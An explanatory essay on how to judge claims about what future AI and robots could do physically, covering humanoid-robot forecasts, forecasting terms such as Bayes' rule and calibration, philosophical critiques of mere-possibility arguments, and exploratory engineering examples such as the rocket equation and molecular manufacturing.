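# Judging Claims About What Future AI Could Do in the Physical World: Possibility, Evidence and Likelihood

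## What it means to call a future ability possible, plausible or likely

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system will be able to do a given physical task, under given conditions, by a given date. Executives, banks, engineers and philosophers make such claims, and investors and governments act on them years before anyone can test the machine. Judging a claim requires some knowledge of physics and current robots, and a fair amount about statistical forecasting. It also requires care with ordinary words, because people discussing unbuilt machines can easily go from calling an ability "possible" to calling it "plausible" and then "likely" without new evidence.

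The claims vary widely in ambition. One of the more modest claims is that humanoid robots, machines with roughly human bodies, will match human workers. A bolder claim is that robots will build the factories that make more robots, so that production could grow with hardly any human labour. Molecular nanotechnology, the idea that tiny machines could assemble products molecule by molecule, is bolder still. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has promoted it since the 1980s, and its feasibility has long been disputed. Humanoids are the easiest place to start because prominent people keep making public statements about them with dates attached.

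### What people have said about humanoid robots

Elon Musk, whose car company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, has made some of the largest claims. At a G20 technology meeting on 1 September 2026, he predicted "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*). He predicted that each would be at least five times as productive as a person, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*. In November he forecast that Optimus would take out rubbish, wash dishes and put them away within 12 to 18 months, or between November 2027 and May 2028, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动*, 2026). On 3 December he told Tesla's shareholders to expect "a very useful robot", made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027, and eventually at least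 one in every American home (KSL, *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*).

These are forecasts. Musk said in November 2025 that "There are no useful humanoid robots at this point," according to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025).

At the CES trade show in January 2026, someone asked Jensen Huang how long humanoid robots would take to match human-level ability. Huang, who runs Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips and sells them to robot makers, answered "This year" (TechSpot, 2026). In November, Nvidia's vice president for robotics, Deepu Talla, told reporters in Seoul that very precise work with five fingers still needs considerable research because the robot's "brain" is not yet good enough (권, 2026, *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*). The two statements may not conflict, because "human-level ability" can refer to different tasks. In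 April 2026, a robot in an all-robot race in China ran a half marathon faster than any person ever has, Fortune reported. If running counts as human-level ability, robots had reached it by the spring, as Huang predicted, but if handling small objects is the test, they had still not reached it in November, according to Talla.

Morgan Stanley expects slower growth than Musk does. Its *Humanoids* (2025) also forecasts about a billion robots, but by 2050, with only 80 million of them in homes. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) gives the bank's estimate for 2035 as 13 million. Musk's figure of about a billion for 2036 is more than 75 times that. Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to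 50,000. If that number doubled every year, the total shipped by the end of 2036 would be about 100 million, a tenth of what Musk expects. Annual doubling would also exceed the bank's 13 million for 2035 by a factor of about four, so neither forecast is a neutral reading of the trend.

### Six things people mean by "it could happen"

We can ask at least six different questions about a robot that washes the dishes and puts them away in a kitchen it has never seen.

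A future ability is *logically possible* if its description does not contradict itself. Hardly any abilities fail this test, but a robot's ability to put away every plate while leaving one in the sink would.

An ability is *physically possible* if the laws of nature do not rule it out. A robot that carries a plate across a three-metre kitchen in one nanosecond is logically possible but physically impossible, because light takes ten nanoseconds to travel that far. Washing dishes at normal speed is physically possible, because people do it and people are physical objects. This shows that some arrangement of matter can wash dishes, but it leaves open whether motors, cameras and chips can.

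*Technical feasibility* means that people or machines could build something with a stated level of tools and resources. The term means very little unless that level is stated. Musk, in remarks quoted by KSL, described how hard it is to make a robot hand that survives wear, stays soft enough for delicate objects and doesn't damage its own sensors. A household, unlike a laboratory with spare hands, can't work around that problem. Price also matters. Morgan Stanley put the cost of one humanoid at around $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024. A dishwashing robot might therefore be feasible as a laboratory machine for years before it is feasible as a household appliance.

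*Plausibility* is how well a claim fits what is already known, judged without a number. Decades of industrial arms picking things up and putting them down support the dish robot's plausibility, while wet glasses and Talla's remark about fingers count against it. Informed people can look at the same facts and disagree. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, called Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking", as Fortune reported in February 2026. Nobody can tell from phrases like these how far apart Brooks and Musk are on the dish robot.

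*Probability* fixes that by giving a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports the claim. If one person gives the dish robot a 5% chance by the end of 2028 and another gives it 80%, we can see how far apart they are, and what happens by then will help to settle the disagreement.

The last term is *demonstrated capability*, which is what a system has been shown to do under reported conditions. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes a humanoid performing a preprogrammed wave for the cameras, which demonstrates only that the robot could perform that wave. Likewise, a video of our robot washing one plate demonstrates only that it washed that plate at that sink. Talla's standard for mass use, in 권's interview, is doing the same task over and over without errors.

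Anything that has been demonstrated was feasible with the tools available at the time, anything feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. None of these implications holds in reverse. Plausibility and probability describe a person's evidence, so they can change when new evidence arrives, even if a robot's abilities have not changed.

### How little follows from "possible" and from "not yet"

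If the dish robot is possible by 2028, it follows only that its probability is above zero. The probability could be 0.9 or one in a billion. (Strictly, a possible event can have probability zero, as when a dart lands on one exact point of a board, but this exception doesn't matter for yes-or-no claims about robots.) People nevertheless go straight from "it could happen" to "we must prepare for it", a habit that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann has criticised at length.

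The opposite mistake is to conclude that robots are unlikely to do something because none has done it yet. Before a robot first beat the human half-marathon record, the lack of a demonstration was no sign that the feat was far off. A missing demonstration counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to have seen one by now if the claim were true. For a claim about what robots will be able to do in 2035, a missing demonstration is a weak objection in 2026 but will be a strong one in 2034.

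### Turning a slogan into a test

Nobody can give a claim a sensible probability without knowing what would count as it coming true. That usually means specifying the task, the setting, the reliability, the resources and the date.

Many public claims specify none of these. Musk's remark that the Tesla robot "has the potential to be a generalized substitute for human labor over time", repeated in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Elon Musk*, is compatible with any outcome, including one in which this never happens. In early 2025, Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here", as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *A year ago, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the 'ChatGPT moment' for robotics*. No particular event would show that it had failed to arrive. Musk's dishwashing forecast is much better because it specifies tasks and a range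 of dates. But it leaves out how often the robot must succeed, in whose kitchen, and whether a person may help, so a single successful demonstration in a Tesla showroom might satisfy it.

"Robots will do the housework" is as vague as any of these. Here is a version that somebody could check:

> By the end of 2035 a robot will do the main household chores, unaided and with 95% reliability, in homes it has never seen.

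The terms still need definitions. The *main chores* are dishes, laundry, tidying, floors, kitchen and bathroom cleaning, and rubbish. *Unaided* means nobody controls the robot remotely, helps it when it gets stuck or prepares the home beforehand. *Never seen* means the robot's training included neither the home nor a map of it. *95% reliability* means the robot finishes 95 of every 100 chores it starts, on the day they are due, to a standard the residents accept and without breaking anything.

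"A robot" includes machines that are not humanoid, so one on wheels would satisfy the claim if it could cope with the homes in the test. RJ Scaringe, who chairs a company that builds factory robots, told CNN in a report carried by KSL that legs are unnecessary in a manufacturing plant. There is also no limit on price, so one very expensive prototype would be enough. The date has some basis in published estimates. In May 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the technology for a general-purpose home humanoid would take "about another decade". In a conversation the bank published, its analysts also guessed that robots would need "maybe five years, 10" of training to reach a high success rate.

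The 95% applies to each chore. In a home with eight chores a day, a robot that succeeds at each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, finishes all eight on only 66% of days (0.95⁸). To finish them all on 95% of days, it would need to succeed at each chore about 99.4% of the time. Changing other terms in the claim has equally large effects.

| Change to the running example | What the claim becomes |
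|---|---|
| Homes from the robot's training replace unseen homes | Easier, because the robot no longer needs transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks outside its training |
| A person may steer the robot remotely | A claim mostly about hands, motors and cameras, since a human supplies the judgment |
| 99.9% replaces 95% | At eight chores a day, one failure about every four months instead of one every two or three days |
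| Only dishes and rubbish, by May 2028 | Close to Musk's November forecast, with a setting and a reliability added |
| A robot in a tenth of US homes, by 2050 | Close to Morgan Stanley's market forecast, which depends on prices and public acceptance as well as ability |

Some claims can be compared without data, because adding a requirement to a claim can never raise its probability. Someone who gives the running example a 30% probability must give the 99.9% version 30% or less. The same applies to a version that differs only in having an earlier date. A forecaster who finds the more detailed story more convincing has made a mistake.

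### The basic vocabulary of forecasting

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another. Suppose a robot tries its chores in 100 homes, 40 of which have stairs. It succeeds in 70 homes, and 10 of those have stairs. The probability of success given stairs is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The probability of stairs given success is 10 out of 70, or about 14%. People often mistake one for the other. A company with an excellent robot will almost certainly release an impressive video, but an impressive video doesn't make it almost certain that the company's robot is excellent.

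How strongly the video supports the claim depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable this evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Bayes' rule* uses this ratio to update the probability that the claim is true. The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

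> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a claim H and evidence E, the probability of H given E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). The probability that H is false, given E, has the same form. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the line above.

Suppose someone starts at 20% for the running example, which is odds of 1 to 4. An impressive company video then appears. They think such a video had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, since companies make videos either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the probability rises to 27%. If, instead of the video, independent testers report a good result from 50 unfamiliar homes, and that result was ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the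 odds become 10 to 4, or 71%. A starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the testers find, which is a good reason not to give zero to anything possible.

The same rule shows how much a missing demonstration should lower the probability of a claim. Suppose that some robot would have a 10% chance of meeting the standard by the end of 2026 if the claim is true, and no chance if it is false. If no robot has met the standard by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and a probability of 20% falls only to about 18%. If the chance under a true claim rises to 80% by the end of 2034 and there is still no such robot, the ratio is 0.2, and the original 20% falls to just under 5%.

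The first 20% often comes from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to this one. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If companies had named an arrival year for each of 30 new household machines and 6 had arrived on time, the base rate would be 20%. Most of the argument is about which class to use. Someone who counted only robots, or only Musk's promises, could get a very different number.

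*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. About a fifth of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 20% come true. One forecast is not enough to check calibration, and Huang's "This year" can't be checked even as part of a larger set because it gives no probability. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without helping anyone tell which claims are more likely to come true. For example, a forecaster who knows that a fifth of the claims of some kind come true could assign 20% to every one of them.

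## When the mere possibility of a technology is used as an argument

In a *mere-possibility argument*, someone calls for action or concern only because nobody can rule something out. Such arguments were common in the 2000s, when funders were paying for research on the ethics of nanotechnology and philosophers wrote at length about devices that nobody had invented. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) traces much of this writing to a misuse of conditionals (sentences of the form "if this, then that").

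### How the "if" gets lost

Nordmann objects to sentences that begin with a technology that somebody might develop and end with a consequence that needs attention now. The technology is improbable, or at best unproven, but by the end of the sentence the writer treats it as if it were on its way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

One of his cases is the argument that if molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise our economies. This would give today's economists a task based on a technology that may never be feasible. Another case, about machine agency, is the argument that if machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change criminal law so that courts can hold them responsible.

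Nordmann's life extension example shows the error most clearly. He accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He rejects the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research will deliver immortality in any relevant period is complicit in murder. The shortened version turns a question about what we would owe people if the treatment existed into an accusation against those who doubt that it will.

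Nordmann contrasts these with the claim that if current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades. This prospect is just as alarming, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Those are questions about present evidence, and anyone who asks them soon finds that the date is badly wrong, because sea level is rising by a few millimetres a year. An "if" claim about molecular manufacturing should likewise lead readers to check the laboratory evidence.

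Writers drop the "if" in several ways. James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos described human enhancement technologies as moving from science fiction "into the laboratory, and eventually into the marketplace", which skips the question of whether they would work. Other writers assume that whatever is physically possible is technically feasible. Nordmann finds this assumption behind many of the promises made about nanotechnology.

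He argues that this reasoning is invalid, that it wastes scarce ethical concern, and that the questions it raises are unintelligible. Each of these objections could be correct even if the others are wrong.

### Is the reasoning invalid?

Nordmann is right about the logic. "If molecular manufacturing arrives, there will be abundance" is a claim about the probability of abundance *given* molecular manufacturing. Someone could put that probability at 90% and still give molecular manufacturing only a 2% chance, which makes the probability of abundance by this route 1.8%. A 1.8% chance may be worth preparing for, but the case for doing so is quite different from the case for preparing for something that is coming.

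It is less clear how many people commit the fallacy. For the murder argument, Nordmann quotes the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. De Grey is making a moral claim there, without saying when ageing will be defeated or accusing doubters of anything. Nordmann is more careful about mind reading. He distinguishes two philosophers who wrote that reading someone's thoughts "might be difficult" from a 2006 conference of legal experts that discussed privacy protection for brain images with far fewer qualifications.

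Nordmann also criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that we should consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann takes this to mean that we must take seriously whatever we can't rule out, and compares it to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof. This reading is unfair because "could well" claims a substantial probability, but the complaint is partly right because the passage Nordmann quotes gives no evidence for that probability.

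AI has since advanced so far that Bostrom's advice looks good. Machine agency, once a premature worry, is now a practical one for any company whose AI agents act on their own. These developments don't make the original arguments any stronger. But a weak argument can have a true conclusion, so pointing out the weakness doesn't show that the technology won't arrive.

### Is ethical concern scarce?

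Nordmann and Rip (2009) made the scarcity charge most clearly in *Mind the gap revisited*, a reply to the editors of a book on nanoethics. The editors held that even a remote possibility merits consideration if it would be disruptive enough, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip objected that this left out the opportunity cost, meaning whatever else people could have done with the same time and money. Ethicists were debating the privacy of people whose thoughts a machine might one day read, but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes help patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities.

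King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, suspect that something similar happened with "grey goo", a scenario from Drexler's 1986 book in which self-copying machines turn the world into copies of themselves. They think grey goo probably took up attention that would have done far more good if directed at matters such as whether nanomaterials are toxic. Drexler later complained that the old fears were interfering with research, and acknowledged that nanoscale manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines.

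These are plausible judgments, but Nordmann and Rip don't measure how much attention shifted or show that it would otherwise have gone to deep-brain stimulation. Their own history of the field suggests that the total amount of concern can grow. In 2003 critics complained of a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology, and six years later there were a dedicated journal and more than 100 papers and reports. They say the technology's grand promises helped attract ethicists to it.

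Real, present issues can draw attention away from others too. As King and colleagues point out, debate about stem cells has concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women. Speculation can be useful even when its dates are wrong. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, imagined a patient in 2010 whose doctor would prescribe preventive drugs based on a battery of genetic tests. Medicine was well short of that in 2010, but the early thinking had helped to produce guidelines and laws on genetic information.

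The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. She argued that we should direct concern to wherever it does the most good, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Excluding overly speculative scenarios from debate would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. It would also be hard to do consistently, because nobody can rank a speculative worry below a present one without thinking about both.

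Roache's example of an unlikely event with terrible consequences was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, destroying the Earth. A lawsuit had tried to halt the collider because of an extremely slim chance that this would happen. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes the example and replies that particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth without destroying it.

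The answer partly supports both sides. Present evidence settled the matter, as Nordmann would want, but only because somebody took the possibility seriously enough to look for that evidence. This suggests putting a little effort into checking whether any evidence supports a possibility, and giving it a lot of attention only if some does.

### Are the questions unintelligible?

The last charge is mainly about human enhancement. Nordmann argues that we can't imagine ourselves as other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to call a transformed humanity better. For example, we can't tell whether the world would improve if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start fighting each other. To get a question they can answer, people treat a human being as a machine with separate settings and ask whether to increase memory or lifespan.

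This is too strong even for enhancement, since people can understand an offer of twenty more healthy years without a theory of ideal humanity. It hardly applies to robots, because nobody has to imagine being a different kind of creature to understand the idea of a machine cleaning a bathroom. "An age of global abundance" is harder to understand, but only because it is vague, and its supporters could fix that by saying what they mean.

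A coherent hypothetical can still be useless for policy. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, imagines a completely safe pill that removes fatigue, and asks whether a surgeon should have to take it. Thinking about the pill may teach us something about surgeons' duties, but the Royal College of Surgeons can't use it to decide what to recommend about modafinil, a real wakefulness drug that has side effects and works differently in different people. Similarly, asking whether parents may leave a child with a robot that never makes mistakes could clarify what parents owe their children, but it would be a poor guide to the robot in the running example, which may fail at one chore in twenty.

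### Exploring a future without predicting it

Nordmann would still allow imaginary cases, which he says philosophers have always taken seriously enough to learn from but not seriously enough to believe. Armin Grunwald, whose reply to the critics first appeared in 2010, gives speculation a larger role on two conditions. First, writers must make clear what sort of knowledge their assumptions about the future rest on. For a scenario about household robots, they would have to separate what a laboratory has demonstrated from what somebody has extrapolated and what somebody has made up. Second, nobody should present the result as applied ethics. Grunwald calls it "explorative philosophy", which can clarify what is at stake but doesn't justify telling a regulator what to do.

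Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann criticizes only prediction, which is one of several ways of thinking about the future. People can also choose a future as a goal and plan towards it, set out several futures to see the alternatives, or study an existing vision to find out who is promoting it and what assumptions it depends on.

Urueña breaks the argument about molecular manufacturing into steps to show where it fails. Someone first describes a future in which the technology arrives and causes abundance. They accept this future as plausible without checking, stop considering alternatives, and treat it as likely or even imminent. They then conclude that we should redesign the economy.

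Exploring several futures makes it harder to forget the alternatives. A city considering home robots could explore one future in which most households have them by 2035, another in which only rich households do, and a third in which the robots never become able to handle stairs. But all three might share a bad assumption, such as that someone will have built a durable robot hand. Urueña therefore wants people to examine the "ifs" themselves. Even after that, the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the three futures look equally likely even if one is a hundred times less likely than the others.

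### Hansson's two tests

Hansson's approach is to test mere-possibility arguments one at a time. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, gives them a standard form, which in slightly simpler words is:

> A can lead to B. B would be bad. So we should not do A.

In the positive version, B would be good, so we should do A. For example, if A is developing nanotechnology, B could be a new means of mind control in the negative version and tiny devices that clear blocked arteries in the positive one.

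Some arguments from mere possibility are sound. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. Hansson thinks he should listen, even though there is no reason to believe the pistol is loaded. The case is easy because he gives up only a moment's fun by putting it down. Research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ is harder to judge. The devices might turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure people whom present treatments can't.

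Anyone can produce an unlimited number of arguments from mere possibility. Almost any action, for example, could start a conflict that ends in war. Only a small selection of these possibilities reaches the public, and Hansson warns that the selection will be biased if only one side has money or passion. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would spread by converting ordinary water until nothing on Earth could live. Scientists soon showed that it didn't exist, but even before that, there was no obvious reason to worry about it more than about countless other imaginary chemicals.

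Hansson proposes two tests. In the *test of alternative effects*, you look for an opposite result of the same action. The original argument fails if the opposite result matters at least as much as the original one, and either it is at least as plausible or nobody can tell which is more plausible. If the two matter equally, they only cancel out, and neither shows what to do. His example is insect-sized flying robots, which an army could use to attack. It could also use them to gather intelligence, and war may become less likely if countries know more about each other. A critic could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a defender could reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open.

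The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether B is just as plausible without A. For example, critics feared a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Any useful new technology could produce such a divide, including whatever we would develop instead, so this is not a reason to single out nanotechnology.

### Testing a danger and a rescue

Both tests apply to claims about AI. For example, someone might argue that governments should ban AI-run factories because future AI could run weapons factories without human workers.

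The same factories could make vaccines or protective equipment in an emergency, and as a bare possibility that is no less plausible. Whether it matters as much depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from fast production, which the argument doesn't address. People can already make weapons in secret with human workers. The difference with AI is that an automated factory would have hardly any staff who might refuse to take part or tell someone. Evidence could bear on this narrower argument, including how often insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes and how few people could run such a plant. The argument also points to a narrower policy, such as inspecting these factories.

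Someone might also argue that future AI could build machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply enough to reverse global warming, so we should develop AI as fast as possible.

An AI that good at engineering could also make oil and gas cheaper to extract, and governments could put off cutting emissions in the hope that AI will later solve the problem. The test of alternative causes reveals a bigger weakness in the argument. Hansson discusses a similar claim, that nanotechnology could provide cheap desalination. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would do it, so the prospect was a reason to support research in general, not nanotechnology in particular. Cheap carbon removal might likewise come from ordinary chemical engineering. To argue for AI in particular, supporters need a credible outline of how it would solve the problem.

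In the nanotechnology debate, Hansson noticed that enthusiasts and critics each saw how uncertain the other side's predictions were but played down the uncertainty in their own. Applying the same tests to both sides' claims helps protect against this.

The tests are less help when the stakes are extreme. If the feared outcome is human extinction, hardly any benefit matters as much, so even a flimsy argument can pass the test of alternative effects. Judging the argument then depends on evidence about the possibility itself. Hansson's example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference in autism, and nobody has proposed a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. Science can't prove with absolute certainty that it never does, but the possibility that remains is no better supported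 than the possibility that skipping ropes cause autism, or that the vaccine prevents it.

### Keeping the probability attached

People can still argue from an "if", but their conclusions need to take into account how probable the "if" is. This argument ignores that probability: if a robot can do the main household chores by the end of 2035, many cleaners will lose their jobs by 2040, so governments should start retraining them now.

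Call the robot X and the job losses Y. The probability of Y is

> P(Y) = P(Y given X) × P(X) + P(Y given not X) × P(not X)

Suppose X has a 20% probability. A single prototype could make X true, so job losses would be far from certain even if X were true, and 30% might be a reasonable estimate. Suppose also that cleaners have a 5% chance of losing their jobs for other reasons if the robot is not built. The overall probability of job losses is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 10%. The test of alternative causes amounts to comparing the 30% with the 5%. If the two were equal, the robot would make no difference to the probability of job losses.

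The conclusion is now that cleaners face about a 10% chance of large job losses. That figure becomes about 6% for someone who gives the robot a 5% chance, and 25% for someone who gives it 80%. A survey of cleaners' skills might be worth paying for at any of these figures, but a national retraining scheme would be much easier to justify at 25% than at 6%.

Sometimes nobody can defend even a rough estimate, and the choice depends on how much weight to give precaution and expected value. The conclusion should still state the uncertainty, as in "we should do this although nobody knows whether the technology will ever work". It still makes sense to put down the pistol when the conclusion is worded this way, but not to reorganise the world's economies for molecular manufacturing.

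## What physics and engineering analysis can show before anything is built

Calculations from known physics can sometimes show what a technology could do before anyone can build it. Drexler calls this *exploratory engineering*, though some examples are older than the term. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* describes how the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that the laws of physics allowed writing the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the entire Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. In the 1930s, Alan Turing worked out what mechanical computers could and couldn't do, several years before anybody knew how to build one.

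### How the method works

An engineer first describes a specific device in enough detail to do calculations. The calculations may use only physics that experiments have tested thoroughly, so the design can't depend on a new force or a material with implausible properties. Where a number is uncertain, the engineer picks a pessimistic value, such as a weaker material or a less efficient motor. If the calculations still show that the device works, anyone with the tools to build it could achieve at least the calculated performance.

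A simple calculation can show whether a household robot could carry enough energy for its chores. Lifting a kilogram by a metre takes about 10 joules, so 1,000 such lifts a day take 10,000 joules, or less than 3 watt-hours. Even if 99% of the robot's energy went on friction, heat and moving its own arms, it would need only about 280 watt-hours a day, which an electric bicycle's battery can supply. The margin is so wide that we don't need to know how efficient the motors will be. But the calculation doesn't address the harder question of whether anyone can write software that lets the robot pick up a wet glass.

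Ordinary engineers also begin with rough designs, but they have to end up with something a factory can make at a reasonable price. Exploratory engineers only want to understand what is possible, so a clumsy design will do. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that the result is a lower bound on what future technology could do, since somebody may find a better design. If the device fails on paper, the analysis rules out only that design.

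The result also doesn't show when or how the technology could be built. Drexler said of the technologies he studies that "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown", according to Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*.

### The rocket equation

Spaceflight is the best-known success of this kind. Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy was a Russian schoolteacher who never built a rocket. His *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) began by using simple mechanics to rule out the alternatives. Balloons can't rise above the air. A gun as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory throw a capsule to 300 km, but during the launch everything inside would weigh about 1,000 times as much as normal. A rocket could accelerate gently, and Tsiolkovskiy could calculate its final speed.

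A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. Suppose that a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass dm at a speed v_e relative to itself. Total momentum stays the same, so the rocket's speed rises by an amount dv, where m dv = v_e dm. Burning 1% of the remaining mass therefore adds about 1% of the exhaust speed, whatever the size of the rocket. Adding up these gains, from the full mass m0 to the mass m1 that remains when the fuel runs out, gives the rocket equation:

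> Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging the equation gives the mass ratio, m0/m1 = e^(Δv/v_e), which grows very quickly if the exhaust is slow.

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, and gravity and air resistance on the way up raise the Δv needed for launch to about 9.4 km/s. Walker's *Rocket Science* gives exhaust speeds for hydrogen-oxygen engines of 4.1 km/s in a first stage and 4.6 km/s in a second stage working in a vacuum. With 4.4 km/s as a typical value, the mass ratio is e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. For every tonne that reaches orbit, including the rocket's own tanks and engines, 8.5 tonnes must be on the launch pad.

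Gunpowder has an exhaust speed of about 830 m/s, according to Andøya Space's *Solid Propellants*, and would need about 83,000 tonnes. The American physicist Robert Goddard tested ordinary powder rockets in 1915 and 1916 and measured an exhaust speed of only about 300 m/s, because they turned just 2% of the powder's energy into motion (*A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, 1919). When he fired a better powder in a steel chamber with a smooth, tapered nozzle, the speed rose to 2,400 m/s.

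| Exhaust | Speed | Tonnes at launch per tonne in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary powder rocket (Goddard) | 300 m/s | About 40 trillion |
| Gunpowder (Andøya Space) | 830 m/s | 83,000 |
| Smokeless powder, tapered nozzle (Goddard) | 2,400 m/s | 50 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, modern engines | 4,400 m/s | 8.5 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, as Tsiolkovskiy calculated | 5,700 m/s | 5.2 |

Spaceflight was hopeless with the powder rockets of 1900, but a better nozzle reduced the required mass by a factor of nearly a trillion. Someone who judged spaceflight by those rockets would have wrongly dismissed it.

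Even 8.5 is difficult, because it means that 88% of the rocket is propellant, leaving 12% for tanks, engines and payload. Walker gives the example of the Delta IV, an American launcher whose first stage would reach only 8.7 km/s by itself with no payload. With a second, smaller rocket on top, the same stage can put 8 tonnes into orbit from a launch mass of 267 tonnes. Engineers avoided the limits of a single rocket by changing the design, without any new physics.

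Tsiolkovskiy left no safety margin. He calculated an exhaust speed of 5,700 m/s by assuming that all the fuel's chemical energy became motion, and admitted that his figure for that energy was "somewhat exaggerated". At that exhaust speed, a rocket carrying propellant three times as heavy as the rest of the rocket would reach 7.9 km/s, almost enough to orbit if gravity and air resistance did not slow it on the way up. With an exhaust speed of 4,400 m/s, the same rocket reaches only 6.1 km/s. He was still right that chemical rockets could reach orbit, because engineers could add propellant and a second stage. A design with less room for changes could have failed because of an error that size.

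He didn't claim to have solved the practical problems, and thought they would take "a thousand times more work than I have done". The first rocket reached space 41 years after his paper, and the first satellite followed 13 years later. The equation was correct all along, but it couldn't be used to predict how long either would take.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler places his work in this tradition. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes factories in which tiny machines would position reactive molecules so that chemical bonds form exactly where the design requires. He now calls the technology *atomically precise manufacturing*. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the idea in about 2015 and listed the performance he had calculated. Each device would place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and perform more than a million operations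 per second. Together, the devices would make a one-kilogram object in under three hours, and a factory could produce its own weight in new factory equipment about as fast.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation added one atom, assembling a kilogram in three hours would take about 5,000 trillion devices working at once, each performing a million operations per second.

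The most prominent critic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, argued that a machine couldn't control a reaction atom by atom because its "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already bring molecules together in the right position without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and Drexler said that his machines wouldn't need water. The two men were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler's popular 1986 book had described assemblers that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", whereas his later proposal covers a limited range of products.

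Other critics accepted more of the idea. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that the idea would work with only a few materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard, stiff ones that Drexler's most ambitious figures require. His objection is about how to build the machines, so it could be right even if a finished factory would work as Drexler calculated.

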